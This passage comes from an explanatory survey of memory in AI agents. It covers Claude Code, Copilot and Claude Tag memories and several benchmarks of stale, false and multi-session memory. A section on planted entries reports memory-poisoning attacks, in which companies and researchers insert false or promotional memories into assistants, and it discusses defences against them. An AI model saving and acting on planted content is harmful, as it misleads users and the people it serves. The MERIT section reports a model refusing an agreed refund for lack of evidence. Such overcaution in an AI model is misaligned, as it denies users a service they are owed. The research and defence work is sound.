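Claude Code leaves out of its notes anything it can work out from the code, which agrees with Gloaguen and colleagues' advice on instruction files. The project notes can hold the reasons and constraints that a new session would otherwise miss. However, Anthropic lists debugging fixes among the things to skip, so the model might not record, for example, that a bulk import corrupted dates.

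Each note has its own file, and an index called MEMORY.md has one line about each. At the start of every conversation, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first. The model opens the note files when it needs them. If the loaded part of the index includes the line "Never change the customer table", every session on that computer starts with that rule in its context window. The memory tool, by contrast, at first shows the model only file names.

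If the index grows too long, Claude Code returns an error that prompts the model to shorten it. Until then, new sessions load only the lines within the limit. The notes don't expire, and they are ordinary text files that users can read, edit or delete. They stay on one computer, so a colleague's agent or a cloud session starts without them.

### Copilot's repository memories

GitHub, the company that hosts much of the world's open-source code, made almost the opposite choice for its coding assistant, Copilot. Its repository memories are facts that an agent can check against the code. GitHub (2026) explains the procedure in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot*:

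1. When an agent discovers something likely to matter for later tasks, it saves the fact, the reason for remembering it and citations to the relevant lines of code.
2. At the start of a new session, the system puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt.
3. Before using a memory, the agent checks the cited lines in the current version of the code.
4. If the code supports the memory and the agent finds it useful, its instructions encourage it to save the memory again with a new date. If the code contradicts the memory, they encourage it to save a corrected version.

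In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change finds that three files contain the same version number, which must match, and saves this as a memory. A later agent that edits one of the files reads the memory and can then update the other two. The numbers are all in the files, but an agent looking at only one file would have no reason to open the others.

Several Copilot agents share these memories, including the one that writes code and the one that reviews it. An agent can create them only while working for someone with permission to change the repository, but anyone who uses Copilot Memory there benefits from them. Repository owners can view and delete them. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also stores personal preferences, which follow a user across repositories. Copilot deletes any fact or preference that goes unused for 28 days.

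Checking citations works less well for constraints, because the code rarely shows what the owner has forbidden. Copilot could cite the rule about the customer table if someone had written it in a project file. If Copilot stored the rule as a personal preference, a colleague's agent would not have access to it. The rule could also expire after four weeks without work on customer accounts.

### GitHub's controlled test

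GitHub compared Copilot with and without repository memories in its customers' everyday work. A pull request is a proposed change that a developer can merge into the project:

| Agent | Measure | Without memories | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | Pull requests merged | 83% | 90% |
| Code review agent | Positive feedback on its comments | 75% | 77% |

The coding agent had substantially more pull requests merged. Out of 100, 10 remained unmerged instead of 17, about 40% fewer. The effect on code review was much smaller.

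GitHub reports p-values below 0.00001 for both differences. If the groups were equal in size and each result was independent, p-values that small would require at least about 900 pull requests and 18,000 rated comments per group. But GitHub doesn't state whether it randomly assigned users, repositories or individual tasks. Pull requests from the same team tend to have similar outcomes, so if GitHub assigned whole repositories to a group but treated every pull request as independent, the p-values are too small.

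Developers sometimes merge code that contains errors, and the merge rate doesn't measure how much they had to correct first. GitHub also ran the review agent on past pull requests, after other agents had filled the memory by working on earlier tasks. The share of its comments that were right (precision) rose by 3%, and the share of real problems it found (recall) rose by 4%.

These results look better than those for instruction files in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that Copilot's agents save facts they discover while working rather than a general overview of the repository. GitHub's test was probably also much larger, so it could detect smaller effects.

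The Copilot test is the strongest evidence so far that memory from earlier sessions helps in real work. But most of the pull requests succeeded without memory, so the test doesn't show how well these memories would support a project in which each session depends on the last.

### Team memory in Claude Tag

Claude Tag is a version of Claude that works in a team's channels on Slack, a workplace chat service. Anthropic launched it in June 2026, and it is still in public beta. Anyone in a channel can give it a task or add instructions while it works.

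In a shared workspace, Claude keeps notes for each channel rather than for each person, such as who is responsible for what and which decisions the team has made. Workspace notes hold conventions for the whole organization, and Claude reads them in every channel. It can add to them only from public channels, so what it learns in a private channel stays in that channel's notes. In the talk *Claude Fable, Claude Tag, and Anthropic's Culture* (Wu, Shihipar and Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic gives the example of a team that wants Claude to investigate outages but ignore warnings in its channel. Once one person states this preference, Claude applies it for everyone there.

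Claude keeps the state of a task outside its memory notes. Each task has its own Slack thread and a temporary computer where Claude runs commands and stores working files. The system discards this computer a few minutes after Claude finishes its turn and sets up a new one when someone replies. Claude still has the thread's transcript, but it may have lost files it hadn't saved elsewhere. Anthropic therefore recommends asking Claude to save its code and post drafts during long tasks. Its memory guide also advises teams to use the notes for stable facts, not a running log of events, because long entries crowd out everything else.

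The published figures for Claude Tag don't isolate the effect of memory. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that an internal version creates 65% of the product team's code, which measures how much the team uses it. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) reports that in August Claude became roughly 30% better at deciding when to join a conversation. It had begun to consider its memory, its standing instructions and other messages in the channel together, so any of the three could explain the improvement.

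With shared notes, a team doesn't have to explain the same thing to several agents, but mistakes also spread. Anyone in a channel can correct or delete an entry by asking Claude. If one colleague tells it to forget a rule about the customer table to fix a misspelled name, everyone in the channel loses the rule.

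## Stale, false and planted memories

An agent may look up a fact it has lost, but it usually has no reason to check a wrong one it finds in its notes. An entry can be wrong because the world has changed since the agent saved it, because the model that wrote it made a mistake, or because an outsider planted it.

### Outdated values

Suppose the web shop's agent has to check 6,000 old payments. The payment service allows ten requests a minute, so the agent notes that the job will take ten hours. The limit then rises to 30 requests a minute, and the agent corrects its entry about the limit but not the one about the ten hours. A later session may reserve a whole night for a job that now takes three hours and 20 minutes.

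Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, call this state drift. The current fact is in the context window, but the agent acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it. Their benchmark from August, StateMemBench, tests for it with 234 artificial conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance. The team built each conversation in three steps:

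1. A program generates a series of events, such as a new rule, a changed value or a temporary exception. It replays them to compute the right answer to a final question.
2. The program also computes a trap answer, which a reader would reach by a shortcut such as repeating an old total.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns the events into a dialogue spread over many sessions.

In one example, a shopper orders ten snack packs a week and works out that two weeks need 20. The shopper later cuts the order to seven a week, then asks for the two-week total. The right answer is 14, and the trap answer is 20, the total from the old order.

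The short conversations contain about 3,000 tokens in 18 sessions, and the long ones 7,000 to 15,000 tokens in about 38. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the answering model, the results were as follows:

| What the model received | Right answers, short | Right answers, long | Trap answers, both lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 13.2% | 17.4% | 64.0% |
| Keyword search | 10.5% | 19.7% | 59.9% |
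| Embedding search | 16.8% | 25.8% | 55.0% |
| Mem0 | 16.8% | 18.9% | 59.9% |
| StateMem, the team's own system | 41.1% | 29.5% | 49.1% |

Most of the traps are outdated values, but in 51 of the 322 questions the trap is the value people mention most often.

Longer histories did not lower the accuracy of most systems, but this is weak evidence that length is harmless. In 39 control questions, the old value is still right, which penalizes systems that always prefer the newest one. Mem0 got 37 of its 57 right answers on these controls and answered only 7% of the other questions correctly, so its accuracy had little room to fall. A slightly different mix of questions in the long set could also hide a decline. StateMem, whose accuracy had more room to fall, did worse on the long conversations.

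The trap rates are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use. Apart from the controls, the team kept only conversations in which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, chose the trap answer at least 60% of the time. The tested models were small or mid-sized and ran without reasoning. A more realistic figure comes from 306 LongMemEval questions for which DeepSeek-V4-Flash received all the relevant sessions, so failed searches could not cause errors. It got 36 wrong, and two judge models agreed that 16 of these were state drift, about 5% of all the questions. When people checked a small sample of failures from several benchmarks, they found drift less often than the judge did.

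### Tracing a value before using it

StateMem keeps a list of current facts and marks each one that a later statement replaces. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 17.4% of questions correctly using extracted facts without this marking, and 29.8% with it. The full system, which also prompts the model to recompute any total whose inputs have changed, reached 36.3%. It needs a model call for every turn of the conversation.

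A simpler remedy applies when the model answers a question, and it can be added to any memory system. The model receives the transcript along with the search results and first writes a short trace that lists, in order, every turn that changed a relevant value. It then answers by four rules: later values replace earlier ones, standing rules take priority over past cases, totals must be recomputed, and a fact stays valid unless something replaced it or it expired.

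Fan and colleagues compared this with a control in which the model received the same transcript but wrote an ordinary summary of the relevant information. The table gives the share of right answers to 60 questions, which included more controls than the full benchmark:

| Model and memory | Memory alone | Transcript and summary | Transcript and trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Mem0 | 28.3% | 56.7% | 71.7% |
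| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, embedding search | 31.7% | 43.3% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Mem0 | 25.0% | 28.3% | 56.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, embedding search | 21.7% | 28.3% | 56.7% |

For DeepSeek with Mem0, about two thirds of the gain came from having the transcript and writing a summary, and the trace added another 15 points. The rules target the same shortcuts that the benchmark's traps exploit, so these gains are probably near the upper end. On LongMemEval, the trace helped the small Qwen model, but it changed DeepSeek's score by at most five points in either direction compared with the summary. The method also needs the transcript in the context window, so it can't be used on a project whose history no longer fits.

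### Plans that turn into facts

A summary can be wrong from the moment a model writes it. For *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts in October from the official code or documentation of agent systems, and 21 of them include sections for decisions or next steps. To fill in those sections, the summarizer has to work out what the agent should do, and the agent can't later tell this plan from something it observed.

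In one task from the AppWorld benchmark, a user wanted to reply to a friend with movie titles "as per their request". The summarizer turned this into a to-do item to send the friend the movie list. After compaction, the agent sent every title in the user's notes, including those the friend hadn't asked for.

To measure how common such entries are, Min and Chen ran GPT-5.6 Luna three times on each of 90 AppWorld tasks, using OpenClaw's compaction prompt. A judge model then checked 26,881 summary entries for a source, meaning a tool output or the previous summary:

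| Section of the summary | Entries without a source |
|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 86.1% |
| All sections | 17.9% |

The judge tends to miss sources, so these shares are upper bounds. Entries without a source were correct almost as often as the others (90.6% against 92.2%). Many of them only restate the user's task, which did not count as a source.

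However, the few harmful entries contributed to most of the failures. Of the 270 runs, 44 failed, and Min and Chen excluded nine of those because the benchmark's solution was faulty. In 29 of the remaining 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. No tool output supported 22 of these entries, and tool outputs contradicted another three. Nine of the 35 failures came from variants of one task, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. A bad entry doesn't always lead to failure. In another task, the same misleading entry appeared in all three runs, and the agent still succeeded in one.

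### Pruning entries without a source

Min and Chen's remedy, Source-Judged Compaction, removes entries from the summary before the agent sees it:

1. The usual model writes the summary.
2. A program splits it into entries and searches the old tool outputs for passages related to each.
3. The judge model estimates the probability that an entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary.
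4. The program deletes every entry with a probability below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.

The next compaction starts from the pruned summary. Pruning once would not be enough, because the summarizer adds new unsupported decisions and to-dos each time, and only about a fifth of the earlier ones reappear in the following summary.

The team tested the method on AppWorld and on OfficeBench, which consists of office tasks with documents, spreadsheets and email. The table gives the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs:

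| Benchmark and model | Full history | Ordinary summary | Pruned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

On AppWorld, the gains are 15 and 12 more tasks out of 168. On OfficeBench they are only five and two out of 95, which could be chance. Average success across single runs rose by 1.1 to 5.3 points in three settings and fell by one point in the fourth, so the main effect is on consistency. The judge costs less than $0.002 per task, and the shorter summaries save some tokens. When the summarizing model judged its own entries, the agent did worse than with no pruning in three of the four settings.

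The judge looks for a source and doesn't check whether an entry is true, so it keeps wrong conclusions that mention a real observation. It also sometimes deletes useful entries. In one task it removed a note that limited a text message to newly registered people. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the restriction from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 failed in two of three runs.

The experiments used context limits of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, far below those of a coding agent, and each task had a single instruction that stayed visible throughout. In a project with many user messages, the same filter could delete the rule about the customer table because it came from the user, not a tool. Min and Chen note that earlier user messages would have to count as sources, but they have not tested this.

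### Features recorded as finished

Checking a note's sources is little help when the note wrongly marks a feature as finished. If the shop's agent writes the code for discount codes and the program starts without errors, the entry "discount codes done" can cite real tool output even if the codes don't work. The next session will pick another feature, and the mistake may go unnoticed until a customer tries a code. Some of the failed runs that Min and Chen examined followed summaries that presented a partial result as complete, but there were too few of these to estimate a rate.

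Anthropic recommends that an agent using the memory tool mark a feature complete only after an end-to-end test, as in its coding harness. The test has to be independent of the agent's own account because one misunderstanding can affect everything the agent produces. If the agent believes a discount applies before shipping but the owner wants it applied after, the code, the agent's own test and the progress note will all contain the same mistake. A test based on the owner's requirement can expose the error by entering a discount code at checkout and comparing the final price with the one the owner intended.

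A note that was true when the agent wrote it can also go stale, for example if the feature it describes breaks three sessions later. Repeating the test in later sessions catches both stale and false notes, but it takes extra time and checks only the behaviour the test covers. The evidence for this comes from engineering reports, not from a controlled comparison.

### Entries planted by outsiders

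Agents read web pages, emails and shared documents that anyone may have written. If an agent saves a claim from one of these, a later session finds it among the agent's own notes, without the source that would have made it look doubtful. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, a guide for developers, warns that later sessions read the content "as trusted memory". The shop's agent might save a false returns address in March and send it to customers in May.

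Companies already try to plant memories in assistants for advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) described attempts to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source and recommend it in later conversations. It found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures don't show how many attempts succeeded.

In laboratory tests for *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) found this weakness, to very different degrees, in all five memory systems they studied, including Mem0, Letta and Graphiti. Using 155 series of tasks, they planted a single piece of text in one session and followed its effects in later ones.

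A few false statements can do a lot of damage. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added false statements to a memory system called Aegis. They made up only 1.2% of its stored content, but accuracy on the LongMemEval test fell from 85% to 30%. The statements were about the test questions, so the same share of random errors would do much less harm.

Aegis checks every entry before saving it. In a separate test, this filter caught 83% of the instructions hidden in outside content, but it accepted all 360 false statements. Karunanidhi, who tested his own company's product, argues that better filters of this type wouldn't help much, because you can seldom tell from the text alone whether a statement is true.

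### What the defences cost

The strongest protection is a store that the agent can't change. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, a developer can attach up to eight memory stores to a session and make any of them read-only. The file system rejects every attempt to write to a read-only store, whatever the model has read. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of a read-only store for an organization with writable stores for individual users.

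The rule about the customer table would be safe in a read-only store. But the agent can't add what it learns to that store or correct outdated entries, so a person has to maintain it. The agent's progress notes still need a writable store, which is the default.

A system that records where each entry came from can treat doubtful sources with more caution. Aegis labels user messages as trusted and tool outputs and web pages as untrusted, and ranks untrusted entries lower in a search. At the original setting, this penalty made no detectable difference to the attack. Karunanidhi then raised it to 0.245 points. Similarity to the query can add at most 0.45 points, so an untrusted entry now had to lead a trusted one by more than half that range to rank above it.

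The stronger penalty worked as long as the answers came from trusted sources. In a store where most of the untrusted entries were harmless, it raised accuracy under attack from 31.7% to 70.0%. When the true evidence also came from untrusted sources, accuracy dropped to 4.2%, because the search no longer returned that evidence for any of the 120 questions. This would be a serious problem for a coding agent, which learns most of what it knows from tool outputs. If it discovered that a bulk import corrupts dates, for example, that memory would count as untrusted.

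Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many search results can be untrusted entries, but has not built this. Records of origin can also control actions instead of rankings. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLineage, a system that links signed records of origin to a check on sensitive actions.

Version history makes damage easier to repair. Anthropic saves a new version of a memory each time it changes and records which session made the change, so a developer who finds one planted entry can look for others from the same session. There is no restore command, so the developer has to copy the old text back. Anthropic may delete versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories still in use, so a team may need to keep its own copies in case it discovers a problem late. Restoring the old text doesn't undo what agents already did because of the bad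 entry, such as sending customers the wrong address.

All of this relies on someone noticing the problem. The Managed Agents service lets developers inspect and correct memories, and Microsoft 365 Copilot records every memory change in the organization's audit log. Microsoft points out that agents usually save memories when they aren't interacting with the user, which makes it harder to ask for approval during a conversation. Approving each memory separately would also slow the work, and a reviewer who doesn't know the right delivery address can't tell that the saved one is false. Neither company says how many bad memories reviewers catch.

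## Tests made of dependent sessions

A missing or wrong note does the most damage when later sessions build on it. Several tests from 2026 split a task into sessions that depend on one another, so they can detect this damage, unlike the recall benchmarks for retrieval memory.

### How failures add up

In the ten-session example near the beginning, an agent with a 95% chance of success in each independent session completed the whole project only about 60% of the time. The same formula, p^n for n sessions with success rate p, gives these results for other projects:

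| Success per session | 5 sessions | 10 sessions | 50 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 95% |

Real failures are rarely independent. Suppose an agent succeeds in every session on half of all projects and in 90% of sessions on the rest. Its average is 95% per session, but it completes 67% of ten-session projects, compared with 60% if every session had an independent 95% chance of success, because its failures are concentrated in half of the projects. Uneven difficulty within a project has the opposite effect. If nine sessions always succeed and the tenth succeeds half the time, the average is again 95%, but the agent completes only 50% of the projects.

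Repairs also change the result. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its failures before they affect the outcome, the success rate per session becomes

p + (1 − p) × r.

If each session succeeds with probability p = 0.95, an agent that repairs two thirds of its failures completes about 85% of ten-session projects, compared with 60% for an agent that repairs none. Memory can therefore help by supplying what a session needs and by letting the agent recognize an earlier mistake.

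### What MemoryArena asks of an agent

MemoryArena, the benchmark by He and colleagues, has 701 tasks with an average of 6.9 subtasks, each in its own session. It covers four domains, with mathematics and physics together forming the domain of formal reasoning:

| Domain | Tasks | Subtasks per task | How the sessions depend on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 150 | 6 | Each product must suit those already bought |
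| Group travel | 270 | 5 to 9 | Each new traveller's wishes refer to other travellers' plans |
| Web search | 221 | 2 to 16 | Each subtask adds a condition to the same search |
| Mathematics | 40 | 2 to 16 | Later results use earlier ones from the same research paper |
| Physics | 20 | 2 to 12 | As in mathematics |

In one shopping task, the agent buys a television and then a compact soundbar. In the third session, it must choose a wall mount. The instructions pair a compact soundbar with an articulating mount, not a low-profile one, but they don't mention which soundbar the agent bought. With the full history in its context window, GPT-5 mini identified the soundbar as compact and bought an articulating mount. With a keyword search over the history, it received the rules but not the soundbar's details. It noted that the soundbar it had bought was unknown and chose a low-profile mount because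 it fitted the television.

A travel task begins with one person's finished itinerary, and five to eight others then join the trip. In one case, Jasmine wants breakfast on the second day to cost within 10% of Rebecca's lunch on the third day, at a better-rated restaurant. Rebecca's lunch cost $48 and was rated 2.9, so Jasmine's breakfast must cost between $43.20 and $52.80. An agent using MemGPT received a note of about 3,000 characters that linked the two meals, and it found a $45 breakfast rated 3.2. The agent that read the full history of 20,000 characters chose a $19 breakfast. In another case, MemGPT did worse because it failed to return the trip's date and starting point, so the agent looked for flights from the wrong city.

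### Raw history, search and memory systems

In the main comparison, GPT-5 mini did all the tasks (the results table calls it GPT-5.1 mini). It either received the raw history of earlier sessions or drew on one of four search systems or five memory systems, including Mem0 and Letta. The table shows the share of tasks it solved completely. The last column weights each domain by its number of tasks:

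| What the agent had | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | Average of the columns | All 701 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 1% | 0% | 6% | 21% | 50% | 16% | 5% |
| Embedding search | 0% | 0% | 23% | 25% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Three other search systems | 0% | 0% | 4–28% | 18–24% | 40–60% | 17% | 4–11% |
| Five memory systems | 0% | 0% | 10–24% | 11–19% | 25–45% | 12–14% | 5–9% |

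The published averages give the 20 physics problems the same weight as the 270 travel tasks. Physics alone contributes ten of the 16 points in the average for raw history. Across all tasks, embedding search solved about twice as many as raw history, and nearly all of that difference comes from the web search tasks.

Every condition gave the agent some record of the earlier sessions, so the comparison ranks kinds of memory but doesn't show how much any of them improves on having no record.

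The partial scores are more informative where almost no task succeeded. With raw history, the agent made 58% of the purchases correctly, compared with 52 to 56% for the search systems and 27 to 50% for the memory systems. In the travel tasks, it met 52% of the requirements with raw history, 45 to 51% with search and at most 36% with a memory system. Memory systems were also slower, averaging 99 to 133 seconds per subtask, compared with 74 seconds for raw history.

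Outside memory helped most in web search, where the record of a task can exceed 120,000 tokens. He et al. suggest that so much text overloads the model and keeps early mistakes in view. In one example, the first subtask asked for a person who took their first degree at a different university from their later ones. The agent answered Barack Obama, and it still gave that answer at the end, with 95% confidence, even though the later conditions concerned a scientific paper and an award in geobiology.

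The web search tasks are a weak test of memory, though, because the last session repeats the original question in full. An agent can answer it without having solved the earlier subtasks. With keyword search, GPT-5 mini got 28% of the final answers right but only 9% of the subtasks.

He and colleagues also report gains from external memory in formal reasoning, but their figures support this only for some of the search systems. All five memory systems did worse than raw history in both mathematics and physics.

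They offer two explanations for these disappointing results. Memory systems shorten, cut up or reorder the text they return, which may make it harder to reason from than a complete and consistent record. The model also wasn't trained together with the memory system, so it may write poor queries and make poor use of the results.

### Why success falls with depth

With every method, the agent was less likely to solve later subtasks. Lost information can't be the whole reason. In the travel tasks, He and colleagues sorted the requirements by the number of links connecting them to earlier decisions. With the raw history in view, the agent met 48% of the requirements with no such links, 29% of those with one and 15% of those with four. Each figure counts only cases in which the agent had met the earlier requirements in the chain, so earlier mistakes don't explain the decline either.

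Another experiment gave the agent something close to perfect memory by supplying the correct results of all earlier subtasks, along with short descriptions of how to do such work. Its rate of full success rose only from 1% to about 3% in shopping, from 0% to 5% in travel and from 6% to 11% in search. In mathematics it rose from 26% to 42%. GPT-5 mini evidently lacked the skill for most of these tasks even when it had the right facts, so its low scores are a poor measure of how well the memory systems worked.

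A rerun with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduces this problem somewhat:

| What Claude Sonnet 4.6 had | Purchases correct | Travel requirements met | Searches solved | Maths solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 79% | 89% | 6% | 37% |
| Embedding search | 55% | 42% | 27% | 37% |
| Letta | 48% | 15% | 23% | 16% |
| Mem0 with graph | 49% | 12% | 21% | 17% |

He and colleagues conclude that the ranking stayed the same, but the gap in the travel tasks widened considerably. Raw history led embedding search by two points with GPT-5 mini and by 47 points with Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6, the stronger model, could use a complete record far better than excerpts. It still failed every travel task, because one unmet requirement is enough to fail.

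### MAGE: storing the state of the work

Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Organization*, blame how most memory systems search. A search by topic returns whatever resembles the query, so it can mix abandoned attempts with the steps that led to the current situation. In one MemoryArena task, a system retrieved the agent's notes from browsing for its fourth product but not which product the agent had bought, and the agent then chose an incompatible fifth product.

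Their own system, MAGE, stores the work as a tree in which the current path leads from the start of the task to the present:

1. Each action and its result extend the path by one step.
2. When the agent finishes a subgoal, a summary replaces the detailed steps in the context window.
3. A model checks the summary and the steps behind it against the task.
4. If the check finds a mistake, the agent returns to the last sound point and starts a new branch. The failed branch leaves the context, except for hints about what the agent tried and what went wrong.

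If the web shop's agent corrupted dates with a bulk import, it would go back to the point before the import and continue with a note about the failure. A summary that records only the current state would omit this history.

Chen and colleagues reran MemoryArena with the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The table again shows the share of tasks solved completely:

| What the agent had | Shopping | Travel | Search | Maths | Physics | All 701 tasks |
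|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33% | 5% | 48% | 40% | 65% | 29% |
| Two search systems | 21% | 5–10% | 36–42% | 45% | 60–65% | 24% |
| Four memory systems | 11–20% | 0–3% | 30–36% | 40–45% | 55% | 16–20% |
| MAGE | 39% | 15% | 57% | 43% | 65% | 36% |

MAGE solved about 255 tasks, compared with 200 for the full history, and used 55% fewer tokens. With two other open models, it also scored 6 to 7 points higher than the full history.

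The web search results contradict He and colleagues', because this time the full history beat every search and memory system except MAGE. Qwen3.6-27B may cope better with long texts than GPT-5 mini, and the instructions also differed. Chen and colleagues told the agent in detail how to search and how to apply the compatibility rules, which probably explains part of the jump in shopping from 1% to 33%. On DeepPlanning, a different benchmark, most of the memory systems did better than the full history, so the full history isn't the better choice for every kind of long task.

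Clustering also has a large effect on the shopping scores. With its full history, Qwen made 76% of the purchases correctly. If the six purchases in a bundle were independent, that rate would complete 19% of bundles, but Qwen completed 33%, so its failures were concentrated in certain bundles. In He and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made slightly more purchases correctly (79%) but completed only 12% of the bundles, just over a third of Qwen's rate and half of what independence would predict. Some of its sessions must have been much harder than others.

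MAGE's advantage comes not only from its memory but also from checking its work and going back to an earlier state. Without the ability to go back, it solved 35% of the shopping tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Without the check, it solved 33% and 10%. The other systems could do neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of MAGE's new kind of memory. In the travel tasks, the agent corrected about 67% of its errors after going back, about the same share as in the example above. Returning to an earlier state is easy in a simulation and fairly easy for code with git, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

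### RealMem: conversations about a project

*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant can follow projects that a user discusses over many sessions. A language model generated more than 2,000 sessions on subjects such as fitness, travel and software design. Each simulated user has about 205 sessions, or 269,000 tokens, with several projects interleaved. The 1,415 questions are natural requests. In most, the user approves the plan so far and asks for the next step. In others, the user changes the plan or makes only a vague remark such as "This is fantastic!" A judge model scores how well each reply fits the current state of the project.

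The table gives the scores with GPT-4o writing the replies, on a scale from 0 to 1. The system passed either the 20 best memory entries to the model or the five original sessions they came from:

| Memory system | Memory entries | Original sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| A-Mem | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Graph Memory | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| MemoryOS | 0.57 | Not possible |
| Perfect retrieval | 0.80 | 0.70 |

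Perfect retrieval gives the model exactly the information the reply needs, so better extraction and search could raise this model's score from 0.57 to 0.80 at most. Short entries worked best when they were the right ones, but with real systems the original sessions worked better, probably because they contained details that the extraction had dropped or the search had missed.

MemoryOS did worst on software design, with scores below 0.4. Bian and colleagues attribute this to the strict dependencies in such projects. They report an upper bound but no score for an assistant without memory, so it isn't clear how much of the 0.57 a model could reach by giving sensible general advice. The assistant also had no tools and only had to write a good reply.

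### Momento: acting for a returning customer

In the 161 tasks that Merin, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *MOMENTO*, designed, the agent does have tools. It makes reservations and places orders for a simulated customer who returns after earlier sessions. A task counts as solved only if the final database is correct, the reply meets the request and the agent made the expected tool calls. Each model tried every task three times:

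| Model | Solved at least once | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 78% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75% | 45% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74% | 39% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 68% | 33% |

The best model solved 48% of the tasks every time, 30% some of the time and 22% never.

Most failures involved a missing tool call, usually a lookup. For example, the agents often didn't check a customer's membership status or benefits. Merin and colleagues think the history of earlier sessions gave the agents false confidence about the customer's current situation. This is plausible, but the test has no comparison without the history, and an agent might skip the same checks with a new customer. Some of the missing calls may also have been harmless, since a run can fail on this criterion even if the database ends up correct.

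### MERIT: when memory repays its cost

Mishra and Mishra used the MERIT benchmark to compare simple memory designs. It groups sessions into short series. In one session, the user states a fact, such as an agreed refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet. A later session can succeed only if the agent knows that fact. A program checks that the fact's value appears in neither the later session's input nor the starting data. A session earns credit only if the agent completes the action during that session.

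Without memory, the agent completed none of the dependent sessions in any of the nine combinations of field and difficulty. It completed 83 to 100% of the sessions that didn't need earlier facts, so the tasks themselves were within its ability. At the lowest difficulty, it completed 55 to 100% of the dependent sessions with each kind of memory.

In sessions where a fact had changed, embedding search returned the latest value 55 times, but the agent acted on it in only 30 of those cases. The automatic check misses some cases where the agent reformatted the value, so the true rate of use is probably somewhat higher.

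Mishra and Mishra also calculate how much a completed task must be worth before memory pays for itself:

break-even value = extra cost per session / increase in success rate.

For easy customer support tasks, a session cost $0.00046 without memory and $0.00066 with a store of facts, which raised success from 0% to 100%. The store therefore pays off if a successful session is worth more than $0.0002. Replaying all earlier sessions cost $0.00126 per session, and the best alternative always gave 2.7 to 3.9 times as much benefit per dollar. Sessions with replay used only about 2,900 tokens each, so replay would probably compare even worse in a long project.

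Without memory, the newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did no better, scoring zero on the dependent sessions in a smaller check. With the full record, Sonnet 5 completed all of them, but Opus 4.8 completed only 75%. Opus quoted the agreed refund correctly, then declined to pay it because the only evidence of the agreement was what the user had said earlier. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably the right behaviour, although it counts as a failure.

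### MemGym: separating memory from other skills

Xu and colleagues ran each task with and without a memory module while keeping the model the same. Their benchmark, MemGym, includes coding tasks, simulated customer service and work on websites. The module shortened the history once it passed 32,000 tokens or 100 messages, either with an ordinary summary or with one in a fixed structure:

| Tasks | Model | Module | Without it | With it |
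|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summary | 42.8% | 42.8% |
| Coding | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 44.0% | 43.0% |
| Coding | gpt-oss-120b | Summary | 22.3% | 19.1% |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 50.0% | 58.7% |
| Customer service | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured summary | 57.6% | 60.1% |
| Websites | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Structured summary | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Websites | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Summary | 34.3% | 35.0% |

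Xu and colleagues conclude that memory matters little in coding, where the agent can reread its files, but helps when past messages hold information that is hard to recover. The coding result agrees with the experiments on compaction. The evidence that memory helps in the second case is weaker than it looks, because the two customer service baselines differ by 7.6 points despite using the same model and the same number of tasks. That difference is almost as large as the largest gain in the table.

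Each of these tasks is a single long run, and the agent without the module kept its history, so the comparison is between shortened and complete records. MemGym's two artificial tests do include a baseline without memory. On questions about code with 500,000 tokens of history, accuracy was 20% without memory and 75% with A-Mem, a system of linked notes. On research questions that combine five or six facts, the corresponding scores were 0.009 and 0.518. Xu and colleagues replaced the real names and numbers in the research questions with invented ones because leading models had scored 0.70 to 0.85 from their training alone.

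### How old the tested models are

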